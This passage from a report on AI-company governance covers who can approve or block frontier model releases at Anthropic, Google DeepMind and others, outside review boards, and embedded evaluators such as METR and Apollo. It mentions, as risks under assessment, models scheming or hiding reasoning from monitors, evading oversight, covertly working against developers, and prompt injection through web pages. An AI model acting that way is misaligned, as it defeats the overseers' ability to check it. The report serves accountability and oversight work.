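The founders' special share will end once most of them have left. The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which normally slow down an outsider trying to take over a board. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point, but he thinks this will happen well after the company expects AI to have transformed the world.

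The Trust's right to approve certain Risk Reports is less secure than its power to elect directors. The right comes from a company policy, which the board can amend without the trustees' consent after consulting them. The trustees could threaten to remove directors who voted for such a change, so their power over directors helps protect the approval right as long as the Trust keeps its majority.

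### The case for the Trust and the case against it

Anthropic wanted directors who could balance profit against the public good when the company's decisions would "reach far beyond Anthropic". Under its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the trustees who choose most of the board have no financial stake in a launch, and the directors who vote on a launch have access to company information and a legal duty to use it carefully. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the Trust as Anthropic's main addition to the basic public benefit corporation.

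After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. That answer was reassuring for investors, but it might worry a safety advocate, because a board that could never dismiss its chief executive would be a poor check on him. One commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* took remarks apparently made by the general counsel as evidence that the Trust would not be a meaningful check in practice. The commenter also thought the board of a public benefit corporation could lawfully dismiss a chief executive at great cost to shareholders, provided it weighed their interests through a reasonable process. On this view, Anthropic's directors have enough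 power but might not use it.

Mowshowitz argues that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke's appointment fits that description, since Anthropic (2026) emphasised his work on financial crises and what he could contribute on the economic effects of AI. A defender could reply that trustees don't have to interpret test results, but do have to choose directors who can and withstand pressure from powerful people, which a central banker has practice doing.

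Anthropic's filing warned investors that the company's mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at some near-term cost to shareholders. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, it also warned that the interests of the Trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders. Someone who bought shares after reading those warnings would have little reason to be surprised if the board held back a profitable model.

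But a long delay would be hard on the company's finances. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It could afford to postpone a launch by a few weeks, but stopping new releases for a year would threaten the revenue it needs to meet those commitments. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a claim by Anthropic that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. The policy's threshold for "highly capable" models concerns this same ability, so the officer might have to object to something that, on that reading, the company has told investors it needs.

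Employees have a large stake in the outcome too. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing before they can sell all their shares, although employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of theirs on the first day. Anthropic's directors might face a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023 if they provoked a crisis before the restrictions ended.

### Who speaks for Anthropic

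Anthropic also has to tell its models whose decisions count as the company's. Its published constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and behaviour it wants the models to have, defines these as the decisions that come from Anthropic's official decision-making processes. An engineer with access to the training system does not speak for Anthropic merely by working there, and neither does a senior executive who goes around those processes.

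This works much like the recognition rules in French's theory, and it settles the easy cases. If the board votes to stop training a model and an executive secretly tells staff to continue, the board's vote is the official decision. As a practical check, Anthropic plans under its Responsible Scaling Policy to log all critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behavior by insiders and for training that departs from the constitution.

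The constitution does not rank the company's official processes. If the board approves a Risk Report and the Trust refuses it, both have followed a process that the policy recognises. The same problem arises if the chief executive and the officer disagree, because the policy assigns the decision to them jointly. Anyone trying to identify Anthropic's decision would have to look at the charter, the policy and Delaware law, which may not give a complete answer.

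### The officer objects and the board is split

Suppose tests show a new Claude model could help a well-funded team design a biological weapon. The Responsible Scaling Officer thinks the safeguards are too weak and refuses to approve the release. The chief executive disagrees and wants to launch next week. He asks the board to decide, but one director is ill and the other six split three to three.

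In the *ordinary case*, where the argument for release does not depend on what rivals do, the officer probably prevails for now. The policy gives the decision to the chief executive and the officer together and has no rule for breaking a tie between them, so the launch lacks an approval it appears to need. The divided board does not change this, because a motion to release the model and a motion to halt it would both fail on a tied vote.

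If the seventh director recovers and votes for release, the board has a four-to-three majority in favour. The policy does not describe an appeal from the officer to the board, but the board manages the company and can amend the policy after consulting the Trust. It could probably authorise the launch, although it would have to publish any amendment by the day it took effect. The trustees could object and remove directors they had elected, but they would have to act before the launch, and the policy does not require anyone to delay it for them.

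Now suppose Anthropic defends the launch mainly by arguing that competitors' models are just as dangerous. The board and the Trust must then both approve the Risk Report. The tied vote means the board has not given the explicit approval the chief executive needs. Even a four-to-three vote in favour would not be enough if the Trust refused. The chief executive might rewrite the report so that competitors played only a minor part in the argument. Neither body would then have to approve it, but the officer would still have to sign the new version.

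The officer's refusal therefore matters in both cases, but the policy does not prevent the chief executive from appointing a more agreeable officer before the launch. If the board has not reserved that appointment for itself, it could pass an ordinary resolution requiring its approval before anyone removes the officer. The resolution would be most useful if the directors passed it before a dispute, since a board split three to three could not pass it.

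## Google DeepMind's councils and launch forum, and how other companies name a decision-maker

Google divides the review of its AI among several bodies, but its current public documents clearly give only one of them, the Launch Review forum, the power to approve a model's release. The forum is at Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, says only that model launches go to the forum for review and that it "approves model releases". The report does not say who the members are or how they reach a decision. The *Frontier Safety Framework*, which contains Google's rules for dangerous models, does not mention the forum.

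### The forum and the councils

The Launch Review forum deals with models, while products built on those models go through central expert reviews and various application-focused forums. This division could leave a gap, because a product can make an approved model more dangerous. For example, Google has begun letting Gemini carry out long tasks in the Chrome browser, where a malicious web page could try to trick it. Google has built safeguards, including a second model that blocks actions the user did not intend. But it is unclear whether the product's reviewers could send the underlying model back to the forum if they decided it was the problem.

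The *AGI Futures Council* has higher-ranking members but only advises. It consists of Google's senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, unlike the council of outsiders that Google announced in 2019. It advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), including safety, security, scientific "moonshots" and international standards. Because its members include managers, it could not be a board committee under the Delaware rules described earlier. Its directors can still take a warning to the full board, a route Blue Bell lacked for food safety. But the council may never hear about a problem with an imminent launch, because its remit is long-term.

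*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) described two older councils inside Google DeepMind. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council, which analysed risks and recommended safety measures. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, then senior director of responsibility, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Together, the councils evaluated research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advised teams on their most important work.

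Both councils also had a role in approving some decisions under version 2.0 of the framework, which Google DeepMind published in February 2025. A model that reached an "alert threshold", an early sign of a dangerous ability, needed a response plan. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the plan, and the framework listed these two councils "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples. Apparently, any one of these councils, or a body the framework did not name, could approve a plan alone. The framework had no rule for which decision counted if one council approved a plan and another refused it.

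Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, had no governance section. The next version's list of changes gives only a date for version 3.0 and no reason for removing the section. The passage on governance forums in the 2026 progress report mentions neither of the older councils. King was still a vice president at the company when she and Richardson introduced that report in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). Her council may still review launches, but its current role is unclear.

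| Body | Members | Subject | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Not listed | Model launches | Approves releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and Alphabet directors | Long-term effects of AGI | Recommends |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Legg in 2025 | AGI risks and safety measures | Recommended; could approve response plans under version 2.0 |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Chaired by Ibrahim and King in 2025 | Whether work fits the AI Principles | Evaluated and advised; could approve response plans under version 2.0 |

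### Who accepts the remaining risk

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, is the latest that the company lists. It defines *Critical Capability Levels*, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm, such as a biological weapons attack. This version added *Tracked Capability Levels* for harm that is significant but not severe.

Staff test a new frontier model before its first external release. If the model reaches either kind of level, they develop safeguards and assess the remaining risk. For a critical level, they also write a safety case, which is a structured, checkable argument that the risk has fallen to an acceptable level. Outside users get the model "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable".

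On paper this is stronger than OpenAI's arrangement, in which leadership does not have to wait for the Safety Advisory Group. Google has to hold the release until somebody at the company accepts the risk. But the framework does not identify the "appropriate governance function". It could be the Launch Review forum, one of the councils or a single executive, and it could differ for each model.

Whoever makes the decision at Google has a lot of discretion. When Google assesses misuse, it considers whether other companies' public models are just as capable and less well protected, because its own release is then less likely to add much risk. At Anthropic, a Risk Report that relies heavily on this kind of argument needs the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google's framework doesn't require any extra approval, so the unnamed function can accept the argument by itself.

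The framework is also vague about who decides whether a model needs a full assessment. A later version of a released model needs one only if it has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the reasons for accepting the earlier version's risk. The framework leaves this judgement to "we", whereas OpenAI's gives unclear cases to its Safety Advisory Group.

Google's rule for small trials is better. Staff can skip the full assessment before giving a model to a few trusted testers, but only if the governance function finds that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a dangerous level. A rule like this would have required somebody to approve Microsoft's trial of GPT-4 in India before it began.

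The function's role is narrower for models used inside the company. If a model has reached a level for speeding up AI development or evading oversight, the function must accept the risk before staff use the model for high-risk work, such as automating AI research. For misuse risks, the framework requires the function's acceptance only before external release. In neither case does the framework require acceptance for further training, so a test that goes wrong, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face breach, would not clearly go to the function for a decision.

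In the framework's one-paragraph section on governance, Google DeepMind writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems. This may well be true, and staff may know whom to ask. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post on a blog by GovAI's researchers, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the governance section for leaving out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. The post gives its author's personal view, not GovAI's official position.

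### Gemini 4 Argon

The most detailed recent example is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, which gives separate conclusions on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* gives the report's length as 217 pages and quotes its summary, in which Google said it could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information, and the tracked level for evading human oversight. Google added that it had put safeguards in place to keep the model safe to use.

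The subject of these sentences is "we", as it was when OpenAI announced its finding on Astra. The word "approaching" also matters, because the framework requires the governance function to accept the remaining risk only when a model has *reached* a level. The quoted summary doesn't show whether Google treated Argon as having reached these levels, as a precaution, or concluded that the model was close but still below them.

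Mowshowitz finds the major laboratories' practical decisions reasonable so far, but notes that all of them increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement. He says this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails if the people in charge only want to look safe. Who makes the decision therefore matters more when it depends less on fixed thresholds.

It also matters who writes the evidence. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's published argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue its own aims while hiding them from its developers. They found new concerns that materially affected the argument's scope, and they warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a safety case when developers write it themselves. A governance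 body that reads only safety cases written by colleagues could miss the same problems, even if it has the authority to refuse a launch.

### Whether a refusal would hold

If Google's description is accurate, the Launch Review forum has authority over releases. It also appears to meet reliably for new models, since Google routinely sends model launches there. But the description doesn't specify a quorum or who decides whether an update counts as a launch.

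Whether dissent is binding is the hardest part to judge. The forum presumably gets its power from Google's managers, who could overrule it or change its members. Alphabet's board could presumably intervene too. Without a published procedure for overruling the forum, outsiders can't tell whether a refusal normally stands or is reversed once someone appeals to the chief executive. They also can't tell whether the forum decides by majority, by consensus or through its chair.

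When councils disagree, the default rule decides the outcome, as with the three-member committee described earlier. Suppose that both older councils still advise on launches and that a new model can sometimes hide its reasoning from the software that monitors it. The AGI Safety Council recommends waiting for better monitoring, while the Responsibility and Safety Council finds that the launch fits the AI Principles. Both councils could be right because they are answering different questions. If the forum needs a favourable opinion from each council, it must delay the launch. If it treats the opinions as advice, it can release the model that day.

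### The case for several layers

Google gives practical reasons for its layered system. It says it combines human experts, user feedback and automated systems that help its reviews keep up with the volume of work. One of its testing teams completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. A single committee could not read all those results and also review every product, and child safety specialists might not recognise a dangerous biology result.

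Several layers of review can also catch more dangers. Suppose three reviewers each miss one serious danger in five, and any of them can stop a launch. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same danger 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But if each relaxes because two others are also checking, and so misses three dangers in five, all three miss the same danger about 22 per cent of the time, which is slightly worse than the 20 per cent missed by one careful reviewer.

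The benefit also depends on each reviewer being able to stop the launch, which the AGI Futures Council cannot do.

The main objection is that responsibility is spread across too many groups to enforce. After an accident, the council could say that it only gave advice, the forum could say that it relied on the council, and the product's reviewers could say that the forum had already approved the model. This is Thompson's problem of many hands, and it gets worse as a company adds reviewers. The objection is a good one, but Google could address it without abolishing any layers by publishing which office accepts the remaining risk, who can overrule that office, and whether an overruling leaves a written record. Google says it has already allocated responsibilities internally, which suggests that this would take little extra work.

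### The December 2025 comparison

Other developers' frameworks have similar gaps. In the December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI graded twelve companies that had published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised frameworks at the summit but not published them.

The researchers adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks and governing the company's decisions, with the four areas weighted equally. The governance criteria include named owners for each risk, a risk committee of managers, rules for release decisions, audit, board oversight and transparency. A framework scores 10 per cent if it barely acknowledges a practice and 75 per cent if it covers the practice in substantial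 detail. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others checked all the scores.

Overall scores ran from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. The table gives the results for the companies discussed here. The last column concerns an executive risk officer, a senior manager who oversees risk.

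| Company | Overall | Governance | Executive risk officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | Similar role, described in detail |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | Related role, little detail |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | None credited |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | Related role, little detail |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | None credited |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | None credited |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | None credited |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | None credited |

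Google DeepMind scored above the median in every area except governance, where it came tenth of twelve. Its framework was therefore more informative about risks than about who would decide how to respond to them. The score predates the governance paragraph of April 2026, but that paragraph names no decision-maker, so it probably would not have raised the score much.

A company that matched the best of its competitors on each governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent, while the median score was 20 per cent. This was the largest such gap among the four areas. The gap weakens the excuse that AI is too new for firm rules, because a company can name a decision-maker without solving any scientific problem.

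The study's main limit is that it grades only what companies write. A company can get a high score while breaking its promises, or a low one because it keeps its careful procedures private. According to the researchers, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Because the researchers counted only the frameworks themselves, Google would get no credit for a Launch Review forum that appears in a progress report.

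This choice affects the rankings. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind overall, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that draws on a broader range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they did not test whether a promised process was any good, so a company could get credit for a risk committee that never refuses anything. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came second on governance. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, but SaferAI's involvement is still a reason for some caution about that result.

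Some of the scores are also out of date. The researchers graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which still included a commitment to pause that the company has since dropped.

### Microsoft, Meta, xAI, Amazon and G42

A framework can give the release decision to a named office, a named committee or an unspecified "leadership". OpenAI's framework gives it to the chief executive or a delegate, and Anthropic's policy gives it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Google's progress report names a committee, while its framework refers to an unspecified function. Outsiders can most easily tell who is responsible for a release when a framework names an office, because each member of a committee can claim to have voted the other way.

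For the rest of the industry, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concludes that it is generally unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Most companies also avoid committing to major steps such as pausing development.

Microsoft and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, come closest among these five to identifying a responsible person, because their frameworks mention a role related to an executive risk officer. Each scored only 25 per cent on this criterion because neither describes the role in detail. Having such a role also doesn't show who makes the release decision, since a risk officer may approve launches, as Anthropic's does, or may only examine decisions that other managers make. Document titles don't help much either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Microsoft's framework as the "Frontier Governance Framework", but that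 framework scored 25 per cent on governance.

The researchers give Amazon, Meta and xAI no credit for such a role. The score measures only whether a company has somebody whose job is to challenge risky decisions, so this does not prove that all three leave release decisions to unnamed leaders. OpenAI also received no credit for a risk officer, yet its framework is clear about who decides.

Meta's framework scored highest of the twelve on modelling how a disaster might happen, with scenarios such as a fully automated attack on a well-protected corporate network, but only 15 per cent on governance. Meta also has an Oversight Board, but it rules on content on the company's social networks, not on the release of models.

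The concern with xAI is how easily a company can change its own rules. Its draft framework set specific capability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version, published in August 2025. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. After the removal, even a named decision-maker would have had no published limit to enforce.

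## Outside reviewers: Google's council, Axon's board, Meta's Oversight Board and embedded assessors

Several technology companies have asked people who are neither directors nor employees to judge their products. Outsiders have no job at the company to lose, so they may object more readily than its staff. But they can't sit on a board committee, which is limited to directors, so their decisions are binding only if the company promises in advance to carry them out. Otherwise they can only advise, and if the company ignores them, they can publish their objections or resign.

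### Google's council of 2019

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss questions about AI, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and to publish a summary of its discussions. Google did not give the council a vote on any product or a right to examine one before launch.

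The council's members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Some employees also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, because Google's work on military drone footage had divided the staff a year earlier. Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy, resigned on March 30.

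Google wanted a range of political opinion on the council, a sensible aim for a body advising on technology that affects everyone. The employees thought someone who opposed legal protections for a group should not advise on whether AI treats that group fairly. Google had picked all eight members, so no independent body could settle the argument.

Google closed the council on April 4, after nine days and before it had ever met, saying that it "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment. The council would have had little power anyway, because Google set its agenda and could ignore its advice. Employees had no formal say over the council, but their petition influenced Google more than the council's members did.

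### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 with outside experts on policing, technology and civil rights. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras. The advice was not binding, but Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, considered it, and the company agreed not to sell the feature for the time being.

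Axon later asked the board about a limited pilot in which police would use drones armed with Tasers, and the members discussed it for about a year. Supporters hoped officers would use the drone in some situations where they would otherwise shoot someone. Opponents worried that police would use force more often if they could do it from a distance. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot.

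On May 24 a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones that could be installed in schools and linked to surveillance cameras to stop mass shootings. The plan was much bigger than the one the board had rejected, and the board had not reviewed it. Before the announcement, members had asked Smith to hold back, and afterwards the board publicly stated its concerns.

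Smith paused the project on June 5, at about the time the resignations of nine board members became public. The nine said Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them and had seemed to many of them to be trading on the recent shootings. Smith replied that it was unfortunate that members had withdrawn before Axon had heard and addressed their technical questions. He said he had meant the announcement to start a public discussion, and that Axon would look for other views.

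Smith's defence is partly reasonable, since Axon had only begun development and wasn't about to install drones in schools. But he had already heard the board's views on a smaller version of the idea over a year. If he wanted to discuss the larger version, he could have taken it to the board first.

The vote alone did not stop Axon. The company paused after several days of criticism from many people, so the resigning members can claim only part of the credit. By resigning, they also lost their influence over Axon's later products. A member can resign only once, and the members most willing to resign over a bad decision are probably the ones a safety advocate would most want to keep on the board.

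### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has gone furthest in promising to obey outsiders. Its Oversight Board is a panel of lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians who judge whether Meta was right to remove particular posts or leave them up. The company, then called Facebook, published the board's charter in September 2019, and the board issued its first decisions in January 2021.

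Under the charter, the board's decision on a post is binding, and Meta must carry it out promptly unless doing so could break the law. The bylaws give Meta seven days to comply. Meta should also apply the decision to identical posts in a similar context where this is technically and operationally feasible. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules, but these recommendations are advisory, although Meta must respond to them publicly.

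A trust separates the board from the company. Facebook put $130 million into it in 2019 and Meta added $150 million in 2022, and the company cannot take the money back. The trustees approve the budget and formally appoint the members. They may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they decided a case. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, therefore could not lawfully do what the chief executive of the third invented company did and replace members to get a different vote. The separation is weaker over the long term, because Meta chose the first trustees and the first co-chairs, and the board will eventually need more money, most likely from Meta.

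#### Who selects the cases

Users can appeal to the Oversight Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals process, and Meta can also refer cases. The board chooses which cases to accept. This is an advantage over the joint safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft ran, because a user can bring a case even if Meta's managers would rather avoid it.

The board had received more than a million appeals by the end of 2021 and published 20 decisions that year, 14 of which overturned Meta. Because it takes so few cases, it tries to choose ones that raise problems affecting many users. A panel of five members normally examines each case, and the whole board sees the draft decision and can send the case to a new panel.

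Meta still controls much of the evidence. In January 2021 it asked the board to review its suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. Meta did not mention cross-check, an internal system that gave prominent users' posts extra review. That October, after press reports about the system, the board said Meta had not been fully forthcoming.

#### The compliance record

In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had consistently followed its binding decisions and had implemented 75 per cent of its more than 300 recommendations. The 75 per cent figure may overstate Meta's compliance, because the board has an interest in appearing effective and its tracking gives credit for partial changes. Even so, a company merely humouring the board would probably have rejected more than a quarter of its advice. In 2023, for example, Meta agreed to adopt, at least in part, 26 of the board's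 32 recommendations on cross-check.

A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the two kinds of decision. In June 2023 the board ruled that Meta should remove a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta removed it but refused to follow the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months. Meta had little to lose by removing one old video, but suspending a head of government could have endangered its business in the country.

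The board also has no power to stop Meta from changing its rules. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. In April the board said Meta had made the changes hastily, in a departure from normal procedure.

The charter sets no penalty for disobeying a decision and no procedure for taking Meta to court. Meta complies mainly because it made a specific public promise and anyone can check whether a post is still up. If it broke that promise, it would also lose most of the benefit of funding the board.

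### Whether an outside panel could judge a model release

A developer could copy much of this design. It could fund a trust, let the trustees appoint a panel of scientists, and promise not to release any powerful model that the panel rejected. A developer releases only a few major models a year, so the panel could examine all of them.

The panel would have to rule before a model's release, and the developer would have to wait for the ruling. Meta's board usually reviews a decision weeks or months after Meta has made it. That is acceptable because Meta can still restore a post that it wrongly removed, though some harm remains, especially if the post was about an election that is now over. A developer can't recall a model once others have copied it. It can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo an attack that someone has already carried out with the model's help.

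A refusal, by contrast, is usually reversible, because the developer can still release the model later. This is a reason to let an outside panel hold a model back but not order a release. If the panel is too cautious, the company loses time and money, and users wait for a better product. Those losses can be large, and some may be permanent if the model would have helped doctors or defended computer networks. A deadline for the panel's decision would limit them. Meta's Oversight Board has an expedited procedure for urgent cases, and its first two decisions under it, issued in December 2023 on posts about the Israel–Hamas war, took twelve days.

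A member of Meta's board can watch a video, read the rule and form a view. Judging an AI model is harder because it takes technical skill and access to company secrets, and experts may still disagree. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, but wrote in a personal capacity. She wants outside investigators to publish as much evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators' work.

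This weakens the case for a panel that would issue verdicts with little explanation. But the company still has to decide whether to release the model, using the same poor evidence. That evidence is as uncertain for the chief executive as it is for an outside scientist, who has no revenue target to meet.

Meta's good record also comes from decisions that cost it very little. An order to hold back a flagship model for two months could cost a developer billions of dollars, giving its managers a much stronger reason to look for a way around the promise. The promise could also face the legal objection from *Moelis*, though a developer could reduce that risk with a fiduciary out like the one in the Goosehead settlement.

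### METR at Anthropic

In 2026 AI developers adopted a different arrangement, in which embedded assessors work inside the company for weeks or months and then publish their findings. The company does not promise to follow their conclusions.

Outside testing was already common. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4, to supplement its own tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often receive limited access, information and time, which can make their results less rigorous. To investigate the Hugging Face breach, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent only six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that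 they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how the company trained its models. He compared the team's members to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to doing this whether or not its rivals did.

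Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

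Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest one investigate a narrow subject and need the company's approval to publish, which lets the company block an unfavorable report. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August Risk Report that covers chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

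#### What METR could publish

METR published two reports on Anthropic on November 5. They came from an earlier project, separate from the embedded team, in which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR spent about eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

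In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit disclosed that it could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore could not check most of the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Helping other developers go faster is a plausible danger, and METR itself was worried about the pace of progress. But McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown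 Calls*, so the official who shares the release decision was defending limits on what the public could learn about the risks.

In the second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold, which METR thought those models had plausibly crossed by then. METR published this disagreement two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, so investors, legislators and rival companies could read it. An internal reviewer might have written the same thing in a memo seen only by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

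#### How independent METR is

Anthropic says evaluators should have no equity in the company they assess. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access to models and tokens, the units in which they sell model use. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it cannot remove.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this falls far short of independence. He notes that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR told reporters it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

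His most important objection is to the comparison with banking. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisors, but Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR's staff know it. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, which give METR stronger publication rights than he might have expected but no power over Anthropic's decisions. The social ties are a reason to be cautious about METR's conclusions, though its public disagreement over the threshold is some evidence that they haven't made it timid.

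### The four assessors at OpenAI

In response to Amodei's proposal, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. On November 16, the day California sued the company, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to independent assessment.

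Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Six of its staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, and will publish two reports. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable. The same limit applies to redactions, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

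Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish the finding. If the logs are outside its agreed access and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

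METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's tests for misaligned behaviour. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the terms in his newsletter, thezvi, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

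| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of internal risk teams, with some exclusions | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can question publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, data and periods; pre-approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence and must confirm some staff statements |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions, outputs and monitoring records from one training run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
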